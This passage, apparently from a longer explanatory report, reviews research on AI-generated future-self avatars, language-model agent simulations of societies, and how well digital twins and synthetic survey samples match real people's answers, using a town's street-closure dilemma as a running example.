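A stable preference can still rest on a mistake. The trial could not show that the participants had correctly predicted what advanced dementia would be like for them, and no later interview could settle that. They may have been wrong, because healthy people often overestimate the misery of illness, and a video that shows a patient only from the outside might strengthen that error. But people choosing care in case they develop advanced dementia may be thinking about their dignity or their families as well as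 how they would feel. The video could have helped them with those considerations even if it taught them nothing about what the woman in it was feeling.

### Conversations with an AI-generated future self

*Future You* (2024) introduced a web-based chat with an AI-generated older version of the user. The chat lowered anxiety and raised future self-continuity, the sense of being psychologically connected to the person one will become. Earlier studies had linked this sense to saving more money and to better health. But people can feel close to their future selves without knowing what those selves will enjoy.

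In a follow-up with 92 participants, *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) compared a text chatbot, a voice and a talking, artificially aged face, each playing the participant's future self for about seven minutes. All three increased future self-continuity, emotional well-being and motivation more than a neutral voice chatbot did. The three did not differ significantly from one another, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants who found the conversation more persuasive tended to report more future self-continuity (a correlation of 0.39).

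These studies showed people a single future. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, tested what happens when the future selves have made different choices. They recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28, each of whom named an important decision for the coming year and two options, A and B. Of these decisions, 37% were about education, 26% about careers and 17% about moving. One participant was deciding between going to law school and starting a family.

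The participants answered questions about their hopes for their careers, families and finances, then uploaded a photograph and a recording of their voice. The system aged the face by 30 years and cloned the voice. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then wrote "future memories", first-person accounts of the participant's life after choosing a given option, including achievements, everyday feelings and sense of purpose. The researchers designed these accounts to show "the best realistic version" of each path. Participants talked with the resulting avatars for seven to ten minutes, while the 37 people in the control group thought about their decision in their usual way.

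One group met only a future self who had chosen option A, and another met only one who had chosen option B. A third group met both. The last group met both, plus one who had chosen an option C, which the system invented from what the participant had written. For example, someone deciding between medicine and engineering who had mentioned a love of teaching might meet a professor of bioengineering.

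| Future selves shown | Participants | Change of mind measured | In this group | In the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 38 | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| B only | 39 | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| A and B | 38 | Switched to either A or B | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| A, B and an invented C | 40 | Chose an option other than A or B | 20.0% | 2.7% |

For the single avatars, Poonsiriwong and colleagues report p-values of 0.068 for A and 0.054 for B, so neither difference met the usual standard of p below 0.05. The evidence for A may be even weaker. The percentages correspond to 7 people out of 38 and 3 out of 37, and the researchers' test, Fisher's exact test, gives a p-value of about 0.17 for those counts even in its more lenient one-sided form. For B, the paper elsewhere gives the control group's figure as 2.7%, which would be one person. The avatars may well have pulled people towards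 the option shown, but this trial alone does not establish that.

The result for two avatars is stronger (p = 0.015). The share of people who switched after meeting both selves was almost exactly the sum of the shares who switched after meeting only one (18.4% and 15.4%). This is probably because an avatar can only sway people who are not already leaning its way. Many participants who met only A already preferred A, whereas nearly everyone who met both selves encountered a contented self who had chosen the option they were leaning against.

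Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend showing several futures by default, because this encourages people to engage with the decision without pushing them in one direction. That is a good reason to show several futures instead of one, but it does not make the preview less influential. A third of the participants changed their minds after a few minutes with characters whose stories the system had designed to be attractive.

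The third option produced the most striking result. Eight of 40 participants chose something other than A or B, compared with one of 37 in the control group (p = 0.019). This suggests that AI can help people by raising options they had missed, as when someone proposes letting vans into the baker's street until ten. But nobody suggested a third option to the control group, and a written suggestion such as "have you considered becoming a professor of bioengineering?" might have worked just as well for some participants. To find out what the avatar added, the researchers would have needed another group that received the suggestion in writing.

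The trial found no significant differences between the groups in how much decisional conflict, sense of agency or future self-continuity changed. Decisional conflict, the feeling of being uncertain and torn about a choice, fell from 3.68 to 3.52 among participants who met only option B's avatar, but not by significantly more than in the other groups. Future self-continuity rose from 3.80 to 4.31 among people who met two avatars, and from 3.80 to 4.16 among people who met none. Albrecht and colleagues may have found a larger advantage for AI because their control group talked to a neutral chatbot, while Poonsiriwong's control group thought about their own futures. If so, much of the benefit comes from spending a few minutes thinking about the future, with or without an avatar.

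Participants who switched also reported weaker intentions to follow through than those who did not. The trial recorded intentions at the end of a 30- to 40-minute session, and some of the new intentions may not have lasted a week.

The number of futures shown seems to matter in other ways too. In *Possible You*, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2025) studied 209 people who explored possible careers through AI-written stories and portraits of their future selves. Seeing several selves widened participants' sense of what was possible, while exploring a single one deepened their commitment. Deeper commitment is useful to someone who has chosen well and keeps wavering, but it might lead someone who has not yet compared the options to decide too early.

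### Changed choices and accurate forecasts

The stranger's rating in Gilbert's work was useful because she had actually been on the date. An avatar may feel like a similar source, but it has not practised medicine for 30 years or done anything else. Its description of contented mornings on the porch is a story that a language model wrote from the participant's own hopes and some general knowledge. The avatar therefore belongs with the photograph and profile, as material for imagining the future, and Gilbert and his colleagues have found such material disappointing.

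The avatars' design also gives some reason to expect them to increase the impact bias. An older self who wears a lab coat, sits in a clinic and talks about being a doctor encourages a 22-year-old to think that being a doctor will dominate how life feels. Because the avatars describe lives that went well, they could help people who exaggerate how miserable an option would make them, but they could also mislead people who are already too hopeful. Participants placed less value on what the avatars conveyed about everyday feelings (an average rating of 5.01) than on the avatars' account of achievements and satisfaction with life (5.85).

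An AI system could come closer to the stranger's report by collecting reports from thousands of people who had taken each option and picking out the people most like the user. It could tell the 22-year-old how satisfied such people were after five years and how much they differed from one another. It might present this through an avatar, but the accuracy would come from the reports.

The studies of AI-generated future selves measured people's intentions, moods and sense of connection to the future, so they do not show whether these previews help people predict their feelings more accurately. To test that, researchers would have to record what people expect to feel and compare it with what they later feel. No study seems to have done this for an AI preview.

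In such a study, a preview could change which option people choose. If people who saw avatars took different jobs from those who did not, the researchers could not easily tell whether one group had predicted better or had taken jobs that were easier to predict. Assigning options by lottery would avoid this problem. In 2003, Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert studied students whose university had assigned their housing by lottery, and Levine and colleagues put the overestimates in that research at about one standard deviation. A new version could randomly divide students into four groups before the housing draw. The first would imagine life in each building unaided, the second would talk to an avatar of a future self who had lived there, the third would read ratings from current residents, and the fourth would talk to an avatar based on those ratings.

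Every student would then predict, for each building, how they would feel when thinking about their housing, how often they would think about it, and how happy they would be in general. Over the following year, they would report on the same three things when messaged on their phones at random times. Keeping the questions separate would prevent the confusion that Levine and colleagues found. To be useful, an avatar would have to produce more accurate predictions than unaided imagination, and it should also do better than the residents' ratings, since those take almost no effort to provide.

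A preview can reduce the average error in people's forecasts without helping them choose. Suppose a student expects her happiness to be 9 out of 10 in one city and 7 in another, but it would actually be 7 and 5. She overestimates both by two points and still picks the better city. If a preview lowers her first forecast to 7 and leaves the second unchanged, her average error falls from two points to one, but she no longer has a reason to prefer the better city. Researchers would therefore need to check whether previews help people rank their options correctly, which is difficult when each person lives through only one option.

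Virtual reality could partly test whether previews correct people's predictions, because one person can try several scenes in an afternoon. In *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* (2023), participants predicted how they would feel in various virtual scenes and then experienced them. They expected stronger emotions than they felt. In a similar study, researchers could give half the participants an AI preview first and see whether they ranked the scenes more accurately. But people don't have time to get used to a scene that lasts a few minutes, and failing to foresee how they will get used to things seems to be one of their main errors.

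Poonsiriwong and colleagues call for longer studies that track whether participants carry out their decisions. Those studies would show whether the avatars' influence lasts. To learn whether that influence was good for the participants, researchers would also need to ask them how they liked what they chose, such as going to law school.

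## How is a simulated society of language-model agents built?

An AI-generated future self describes one life, but the future of the baker's street depends on thousands of people who react to one another. If enough drivers stay away, the butcher next door may close, and then even people who walk into town have less reason to come. Modellers study chain reactions like this by simulating many people, using either hand-written rules or a language model.

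### From written rules to language models

The economist Thomas Schelling designed one of the best-known agent-based models around 1970. It scatters red and blue households over a grid with some empty squares, where each household has up to eight neighbours. In one version, a household stays if at least three neighbours share its colour, and otherwise moves to an empty square that meets this condition. Every household is therefore content to be in the minority. But when a red household with only two red neighbours moves away, one of those neighbours may drop from three red neighbours to two, so it moves as well. After many such moves, the grid usually separates into large red and blue areas, although no household wanted that.

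Anyone can check Schelling's rule, but it covers only one consideration. His households cannot respond to a rent rise or a new school unless the modeller writes another rule. Similarly, if the town's modeller gives shoppers only the options of driving in, walking or going to the retail park, the model will never show neighbours sharing lifts. *GPLab* (Zhang, Peng and Ren, 2026) argues that the hand-written rules in conventional models adapt poorly to realistic decisions and new policies. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds that such models often represent opinions as numbers and use equations in place of the conversations real people have.

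A language model can respond to a description of a policy without a hand-written rule, but people then can't read a rule to find out why it responded as it did. If a simulated shopper goes to the retail park, the model can generate a reason, but that text may not explain the choice.

### How a generative agent works

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced a design that many later systems build on. Its simulation places 25 agents in a small game town. At each step, a program sends the language model a description of an agent and its situation, and the model writes what the agent does next. Saying that an agent "decides" or "remembers" is shorthand for this process.

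Each agent starts with a persona, a paragraph about its job, character and relationships. One persona describes a pharmacist who loves helping people, lives with his wife and son, and likes discussing local politics with a colleague. The program stores each phrase as a memory, then adds a memory for whatever the agent does or notices, including minor details such as an empty refrigerator.

The list soon becomes too long to fit in a prompt, so the program scores every memory for recency, importance and relevance. Recency falls by 0.5% for each hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. To score relevance, the program turns the memory and a description of the current situation into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, and measures how close the two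 lists are. It then rescales the three kinds of score to run from 0 to 1 and adds them.

Suppose the baker's agent has three memories when news of the closure arrives. The model has rated their importance at 2, 7 and 8, and their similarity to the news is 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She swept the shop floor | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
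| A regular customer said he would go elsewhere if he couldn't park | 168 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| She quarrelled with her sister | 24 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.98 |

If the prompt had room for only one memory, the agent would respond to the closure with the quarrel in mind but not the customer's warning. Park and colleagues gave the three scores equal weight. Doubling the weight on relevance would reverse the order, with 2.83 for the customer's warning and 2.14 for the quarrel. Real prompts hold many more memories, but an agent may have thousands to choose from.

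Agents that had only a list of events to draw on behaved rather shallowly. When a user asked an agent called Klaus to choose someone to spend an hour with, he picked a neighbour he often passed but barely knew. The designers therefore added reflection. Once the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the program gives the language model the agent's latest 100 memories and prompts it for broad questions that those memories could answer. The program then retrieves the memories relevant to each question, prompts the model for general conclusions and stores the conclusions as new memories. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

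The model also plans the agent's day, first in outline and then in finer detail, which *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (2023) calls coarse-to-fine planning. The agent then acts, and the environment, a separate program that tracks places and objects, works out the result. If a user sets a stove on fire, the agent notices at the next step, turns it off and makes breakfast again. The new events go into memory and the loop repeats.

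In one run, Park and colleagues gave an agent playing a café owner the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited other agents without a script, they passed the news on, and five turned up at the right time. The researchers were testing whether the agents were believable, and compared them to Disney characters, but a believable agent may still do something that few real people in its role would do.

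### Where the simulated people come from

Park's team wrote its 25 personas by hand. For a larger town, a designer can ask a language model to invent the residents. This saves time and money, but the result reflects the model's biases and may include too many cafés and too few people who work night shifts.

A designer can instead start from census or survey data. Drawing each trait separately would produce some absurd personas, such as 19-year-old retired surgeons. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by drawing traits in order, so that later ones depend on earlier ones. To draw a trait, the program takes each possible value's share of the whole population, adjusts it for the persona's other traits, and sets it to zero if the combination is impossible. For example, if a persona's first language is English, its English proficiency will probably be native, could be basic, and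 cannot be none.

Agents with realistic profiles may still behave unrealistically. In a simulation of vaccine hesitancy, agents based on census data sometimes acted inconsistently with their assigned demographics. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which uses an OECD survey of adult skills to simulate how different Canadians would judge their country's AI strategy, cites this earlier result.

Interviews provide much more detail. Park's *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* describes agents built from interviews with 1,052 people about their lives. These agents can reproduce many of the interviewees' survey answers. An interview could reveal things that no census records, such as that the baker's mother founded the shop and that the baker would rather lose money than move. But interviews are slow to collect, and interviewees may be easy to recognise. To protect them, *Synonymix* (2026)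 blends many life stories into composite personas that don't copy any one person.

With a limited budget, the town might have to choose between 50 interviews and thousands of brief profiles. The profiles would be better for estimating how many people drive in from the villages, and the interviews for finding out what would make them stop driving in.

### One week in the car-free town

Researchers can introduce a policy into the simulation in several ways. AgentSociety lets them change an agent's description before the start, change its mood or opinions during the run, or send it a message. They can also change the environment, for example by blocking a road on the map. Simulating a road closure would probably require both the message and the blocked road, because drivers who got no message would learn of the closure only when they reached the barrier, and drivers who read about it could still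 drive through if the road weren't blocked.

A simulated week might have just three agents: the baker, a tenant who lives above the shops, and a driver from the villages who normally buys bread on Tuesdays and Saturdays.

| Day | What happens | What the designer has chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The program closes the street on its map and sends all three agents a notice. | The wording of the notice. "Closed to protect children" could produce a different response from "closed to cars". |
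| Tuesday | The driver plans his errands and goes to the retail park. | The alternatives on the map. He cannot take a bus that the designer left out. |
| Wednesday | The tenant buys a loaf and tells the baker how well she slept. | Who meets whom, and how often they talk. |
| Thursday | The baker's recent memories trigger a reflection, and she concludes that drivers have abandoned her. | The threshold for reflection. With a higher one, she would have waited for more evidence. |
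| Friday | She plans to deliver bread to the villages, but the program has no way to carry out deliveries. | The actions that the environment can process. |
| Saturday | The driver parks at the edge of town, walks for eight minutes and buys his bread. | Walking speeds, parking charges and the weather. |
| Sunday | The program counts visits and takings, and each agent rates the closure from 1 to 5. | Which outcomes to count, how to word the survey, and when to stop. |

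The closure might not be why the driver made one visit instead of two, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The designer would need to run the week many times with and without the closure, then compare the averages. Even then, a week is too short for the driver to form a new habit or for the bakery to go out of business.

These choices can matter as much as the agents do. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave the same simulated traders five different sets of market rules. The traders achieved between 56% and 89% of the possible gains from trade, depending on the rules.

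### Three policy simulators

Systems that their makers call policy simulators can do very different things. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents* (Xia, Horian and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest of the three covered here. It used a survey of 1,068 tenants in the Netherlands to study reactions to energy-saving renovations. Each simulated tenant has one of seven personas for what might put the tenant off, such as "Financially Alarmed", and one of five for what the tenant might hope to gain. The prompt combines these two descriptions with a short checklist about burdens, uncertainty and benefits, and the model answers a survey question with a number from 1 to 5. The agents have no memory store or simulated town, and they never interact with each other.

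The personas raised the rate at which GPT-3.5, an old model, matched the real tenant's answer from 25% to 31%. The best result, from a smaller model trained on some of the survey answers, was 37%. But 36% of all the survey answers were the neutral 3, so a program that always guessed 3 would have done almost as well. Xia and colleagues also count predictions that fall within one point of the real answer. Their best model scored 78% on this measure, and always guessing 3 would score about 73%.

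AgentSociety, from Tsinghua University, is much closer to a whole society. It has run more than 10,000 agents, each with emotions, a hierarchy of needs and attitudes scored from 0 to 10. The agents travel around a city based on real maps, send messages to family, friends and colleagues, and earn and spend money. A simulated statistics office reports GDP and working hours, and researchers can interview or survey the agents without interrupting them. Piao and colleagues have used it to study political polarisation, a hurricane and universal basic income, and report that the results agree with real-world findings.

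Much of AgentSociety still runs on hand-written rules. When an agent wants to go out, the program chooses the destination with a formula that makes each place's chance proportional to its attractiveness divided by its distance to the power β. Suppose the town centre and the retail park are equally attractive, and a villager lives 4 km from the first and 6 km from the second. The villager's chance of choosing the centre is 60% if β is 1 and 69% if β is 2. The designers have good reason to use the formula, since it saves computing power and fits the way people really travel, but a result about shopping trips may therefore depend more on β than on the language model.

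The rules also limit what a simulation can show. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that their economy does not model unemployment or wage negotiations. A simulation of a basic income in that economy could therefore show agents choosing to work fewer hours, but not whether people who lost their jobs would find new ones more easily.

GPLab also connects several parts of society, so that a change in one can spread to others. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two policy cases and found that the effects varied with the strength of the policy and between groups, and that emotions and opinions shifted over time. They also report that agents behaved consistently, kept coherent traits, and scored highly for rationality in five policy scenarios. These checks are useful for finding faults in the program, but real people are often inconsistent, and a perfectly rational agent might be a poor guide to how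 a real person would behave.

AgentSociety could help the car-free town predict where its shoppers would go, but only if someone first checked its travel formula against local counts.

### More agents, or better ones?

Companies such as Simile and Aaru now sell simulated populations, mostly to businesses that want to know how people would react to a product or an advertisement before launching it. Joon Sung Park, the lead author of *Generative Agents*, co-founded Simile. Research groups have announced simulated populations as large as humanity.

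MatrAIx contains 8.3 billion persona records, about one for every person alive. A record becomes an agent only when someone connects it to a language model. Li, Hao and colleagues report 18,189 trials on eight tasks, such as asking a chatbot for a meal plan. The agents in these trials did not interact with one another. In a separate test, agents showed the behaviour their personas called for in 366 of 400 trials. That is good evidence that the agents follow their descriptions, but it does not show that real people who fit the descriptions would do the same. Li, Hao and colleagues say that human studies are still needed before anyone applies the results to real populations.

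*S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger simulation, run at the University of Hong Kong. The researchers created 500 million household personas and used 12 million of them. Each household could put off a 20,000-yuan purchase, borrow half the price, or borrow all of it. It then faced the same choice for a 30,000-yuan purchase with a higher credit limit. A small language model made the 24 million choices, and an accounting program tracked each household's cash and debts for a year. The run took about four hours. Average spending was 2,887 yuan higher with the larger purchase and credit limit. These households did not interact either, so one household's purchase could not affect what another wanted to buy.

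Adding agents reduces random error but not the errors that agents share. If half of a population supports a policy, a random sample of 1,000 people will usually give an estimate within 3 percentage points of the true share, and a sample of 12 million will usually be within 0.03. But in the Hong Kong simulation, all 2,364,307 households headed by someone aged 65 or over put off both purchases, and another ten million households from the same model would probably have done the same. The language of the prompt also affected the results. In a smaller set of cases, raising the price and the credit limit by 50% increased average spending by 17,148 yuan when the prompts were in English and by 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese.

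Li, Wang and colleagues also compared their models with real data. According to *GPS-Bench* (2026), a review of 35 studies with generative agents found that in 15 of them, researchers checked only whether the results seemed plausible. On financial survey questions, the Hong Kong model chose the respondent's real answer 74.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for always choosing the most common answer to each question. In a separate test, Li, Wang and colleagues used several models to predict what 1,060 Chinese households spent in 2018. The best model's average error was 2% smaller than the error from assuming that each household's spending would stay the same, but its forecasts were 19.7% too low on average. A small model of the kind used to simulate the 12 million households had an average error 38% larger than the error from that assumption.

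## How closely do simulated people match real ones?

Simulated people come fairly close to real ones on familiar survey questions, especially when researchers have interviewed the real people at length. They do much worse on unfamiliar questions, such as whether to close a particular town centre. Simulated members of the same group also tend to be too alike. A language model can produce a thousand residents' opinions of the closure in minutes, but the council could be misled if it used them in place of its survey.

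Researchers test two main kinds of simulation. A personal twin simulates one real person, so researchers can compare its answers with that person's. A silicon sample is a pool of simulated respondents that represents a population, so researchers can compare its totals with those of an ordinary poll.

### Five measures of a match

Individual accuracy measures how closely each twin's answers match those of the person it represents. Some researchers count only exact matches, while others give partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0 under the first method and 0.83 under the second, because it missed by a sixth of the scale's range.

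People sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again. Relative accuracy adjusts for this by dividing the twin's accuracy by the share of answers that the person repeats. If the baker's twin matches 68% of her answers, and she repeats 80% of her own two weeks later, the twin scores 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85. A program with no information about the baker could score as high, so 0.85 does not mean that the twin captures 85% of what is distinctive about her. Suppose that on each question 68% of the townspeople give the same answer. A program that always gave the most common answer would match 68% of answers on average and would also score about 0.85.

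Three other measures help expose such a program. Correlation across people shows whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also give higher answers, with 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one. The error in the average is the gap between the twins' average answer and the real people's. Spread compares the variation in the twins' answers with the variation in real people's answers. In the table, two programs predict how four residents will rate the closure from 1 to 5.

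| | Real rating | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Driver from the villages | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Parent | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Tenant above the shops | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Individual accuracy (lenient) | | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correlation across people | | 0 | 1 |
| Error in the average | | 0 | 1 point |
| Spread, relative to real people | | 0 | 1 |

Both programs' predictions are off by one point for every resident. Program A gets the town's average right but doesn't distinguish supporters from opponents. Program B ranks the residents correctly but predicts an average rating of 4 when the actual average is 3. A would therefore be more useful to the council for estimating overall support, and B for finding out who objects.

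### What a two-hour interview adds

The most favourable evidence comes from the study of 1,052 interviewed Americans. Its first version reported a relative accuracy of 85% on survey questions. The researchers have since rebuilt the agents with a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and retitled the paper. The latest version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), reports 88% for agents built from interviews and 92% for agents that also had people's survey answers.

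An AI voice interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life story, work, health, money and politics. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games. The researchers gave the language model different amounts of information about each person and had it predict that person's answers to 150 survey questions. They excluded questions that nearly repeated one from the interview.

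| Source of the prediction | Exact matches | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Agent given age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| Agent given the interview | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Agent given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

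Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 0.75, so a score of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks. The gap between the most common answer and the person's own consistency is about 20 percentage points, and a more useful measure is how much of that gap each agent closes. Agents given the interview close half of it, agents given the combined information close two-thirds, and agents given demographics close only about a twentieth.

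Some of the agents' success comes from finding or inferring answers. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, the model could infer that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. The best agents also had the person's answers to the rest of the survey, often including answers to closely related questions. A town would rarely have this much relevant information about its residents.

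The agents did not predict people's choices about money well. In games that involved sharing or contributing money, the best-informed agents were no more accurate than a program that predicted the participants' average choice every time. Within each game, the correlation across people between predicted and actual choices was 0.11, compared with 0.44 between participants' own choices two weeks apart. So even if an agent predicted what the baker's customers would think of the closure, it might not predict whether they would still buy her bread.

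The agents were also a worse guide to the population as a whole than the participants' own answers. Park and colleagues compared both with the public results of the 2022 General Social Survey on 132 questions. On average, about 7% of the 2022 answers would have to change to match the participants' answers, compared with about 11% to match the best agents' answers. If a good poll has already covered a question, its results may be a better guide to public opinion than a new simulation.

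Three of the researchers co-founded the simulation company Simile, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. For privacy reasons, they have not released the interviews, so outsiders cannot fully repeat the work.

### When personal data barely helps

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got a much less favourable result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and background. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared the twins with them on 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

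The twins' average accuracy by the lenient method was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins with only demographic information, 0.734 for the language model with no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers. The hundreds of extra questions therefore added almost nothing to accuracy. They helped more with telling people apart, raising the correlation across people from 0.15 to 0.20, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' averages also differed from real people's by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error to expect from surveying ten people.

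One of the five distortions Peng and colleagues describe is "insufficient individuation": the twins' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. They were closest to those of the demographics-only twins, which is evidence of stereotyping. A twin of the baker might answer like a typical woman of her age and income, even though the researchers had supplied hundreds of facts that set her apart.

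The twins also showed representation bias, meaning that they were more accurate for some groups than for others. Their answers had ideological biases too, such as more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than the real participants expressed. The answers were also too rational and too well informed. On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to be perfectly accurate where people made mistakes. In the town's simulation, this could mean that every shopper knows about the new car park behind the station, when many real shoppers would reach the barrier and go home because they didn't know about it.

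Most of the results come from GPT-4.1, but newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. The highest correlation from any version was 0.23. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical program on up to 650 real people's answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Even with that advantage, the program could not predict these answers well from the 500 questions. The twins are poor copies of people, partly because people's reactions to new situations are hard to predict from questionnaires.

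### Polls without respondents

Pollsters have a strong reason to want silicon samples to work, because only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans respond to their calls and texts. But in 2024, Bisbee and colleagues published an early warning that simulated answers could have the wrong averages and too little variation. Later tests have used better models and more elaborate methods.

Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, has run several such tests. Morris, in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, found that the first, in 2025, had average errors of 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the language model. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe a question in that test about whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes could be built. This is the closest any of these polling tests came to the town's dilemma, and the simulation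 was wrong about which side was more popular. It also produced almost no "don't know" answers. A later Verasight test, with 52 mostly non-political questions, had an average error of 14.5 points.

In its most ambitious test, Verasight drew 1,000 simulated people from census records, used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate their political attitudes, and asked GPT-5.4 how likely each of them was to give each answer. The average error over 16 questions was 6.6 points. A random sample of about 40 people would do roughly as well on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, if they all replied. The error was 2.1 points for President Trump's approval rating and 1.8 points for which party people would vote for in Congress, but 12.8 points for whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from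 6.8 to 6.7 points.

Morris and colleagues attribute the pattern to party loyalty, which largely determines the answers to some questions but not others. The 2026 Senate elections were a favourable case for simulation because party matters so much to how people vote. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. The simulation's typical error in the margin between the parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of ordinary polls on the same day, using a measure that gives extra weight to large misses. Verasight has a commercial interest in finding that simulations fail, but the simulation did not do drastically worse than the polls here.

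The Pew Research Center, which also surveys real people, published its own test of simulated surveys in September 2026. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults. *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that they exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

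For example, suppose half the town drives regularly, and 60% of drivers oppose the closure while 60% of everyone else supports it. If a language model gives each simulated person the most likely answer for their group, every driver will oppose the closure and everyone else will support it. The simulation will correctly show that the town is evenly split, but it will be wrong by 40 percentage points about each group. It will also leave out the 40% of drivers who support the closure, who might be best placed to persuade the rest.

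If 60% of a group would give one answer and 40% the other, a simulation that gives everyone the more common answer matches 60% of people but shows no disagreement. Drawing answers at random in the right proportions would reproduce the split but match only 52% of people (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Developers who choose a method for its individual accuracy may therefore get a worse picture of how much people disagree.

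Verasight's most ambitious test made Democrats and Republicans too similar by pulling both towards an even split, the opposite of the error Pew found. The method may be responsible. Verasight asked the model for probabilities instead of single answers, and estimated each simulated person's party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, so some Democrats could have ended up with a Republican's voting history. If the method is responsible, a council could not correct for flattening by a standard amount, because the direction of the error would depend on how the sample was built.

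### Why the results differ so much

Detailed personal information raised accuracy by 12 percentage points in Park and colleagues' study and by 0.2 points in Peng and colleagues'. The studies measured accuracy differently, which is the only reason their headline figures, 73% and 0.75, look similar. Park and colleagues counted exact matches, so random guessing scored 35%, while Peng and colleagues gave credit for near misses, so random guessing scored 63%.

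Correlations allow a fairer comparison, provided both studies calculate them in the same way. As Peng and colleagues pointed out, the interview study originally calculated them across each person's answers to different questions. An agent can do well on that measure by predicting which questions tend to get high answers from everyone. The latest version of the study also includes correlations across people. On survey questions with ordered answers, the best agents reached 0.64. The method used for those questions estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes, and it tends to give higher figures than an ordinary correlation. In the money games the figure was 0.11, lower than the 0.20 for Peng and colleagues' twins.

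The same agents therefore did much better than those twins on one kind of task and worse on another, which suggests that the kind of question explains much of the disagreement. The General Social Survey covers religion, politics, family and trust in institutions. A long interview covers similar topics, and a person's answers to such questions tend to be correlated. Weekly church attendance helps a lot in predicting someone's view of prayer in schools, but helps little in predicting whether they would share a particular article.

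The choice of language model matters less than having interviews with the people being simulated. Park and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older model than the main one in Peng and colleagues' study, and interviews still raised accuracy from 56% to 66%.

Park and colleagues also looked for the five distortions in their own agents. Agents given a person's interview and survey answers agreed with that person on 73% of questions and with an agent that had no personal information on 64%, so they were no longer closer to the generic agent than to the person. The spread of the agents' answers was 70% of real people's with demographics alone and 87% with the interview and survey answers. But the extra information did not reduce the agents' excess rationality in the money games.

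The polling tests mostly measured the error in a population's average, and they used less detailed profiles than a two-hour interview provides. A simulation can be accurate about Trump's approval rating without being accurate about any particular voter, just as Program A was accurate about the town but not its individual residents.

Agents built on long interviews might give a council useful estimates of residents' general attitudes to traffic or local taxes. But the council's actual question is about a trade-off that most residents have not yet considered, which makes it more like the new situations in Peng and colleagues' study or Verasight's zoning question. The council should put the same question to a few hundred real residents and compare the answers. If the simulation did badly, it could use the residents' answers as a small survey.

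### The people whom simulations represent worst

Peng and colleagues' twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. In Park and colleagues' study, the agents did worst for people who had not finished high school and for households with incomes under $10,000. In Verasight's first test, the average error was about 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents, and errors for the smallest groups reached 30 points. Pew's finding about Black adults fits this pattern. Stereotyping is likely to cause the largest errors for people whose views are unusual for their group, such as Black Republicans.

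The evidence on political views is less consistent. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for moderates than for people with strong views, but Park and colleagues' interview-based agents were least accurate for moderates.

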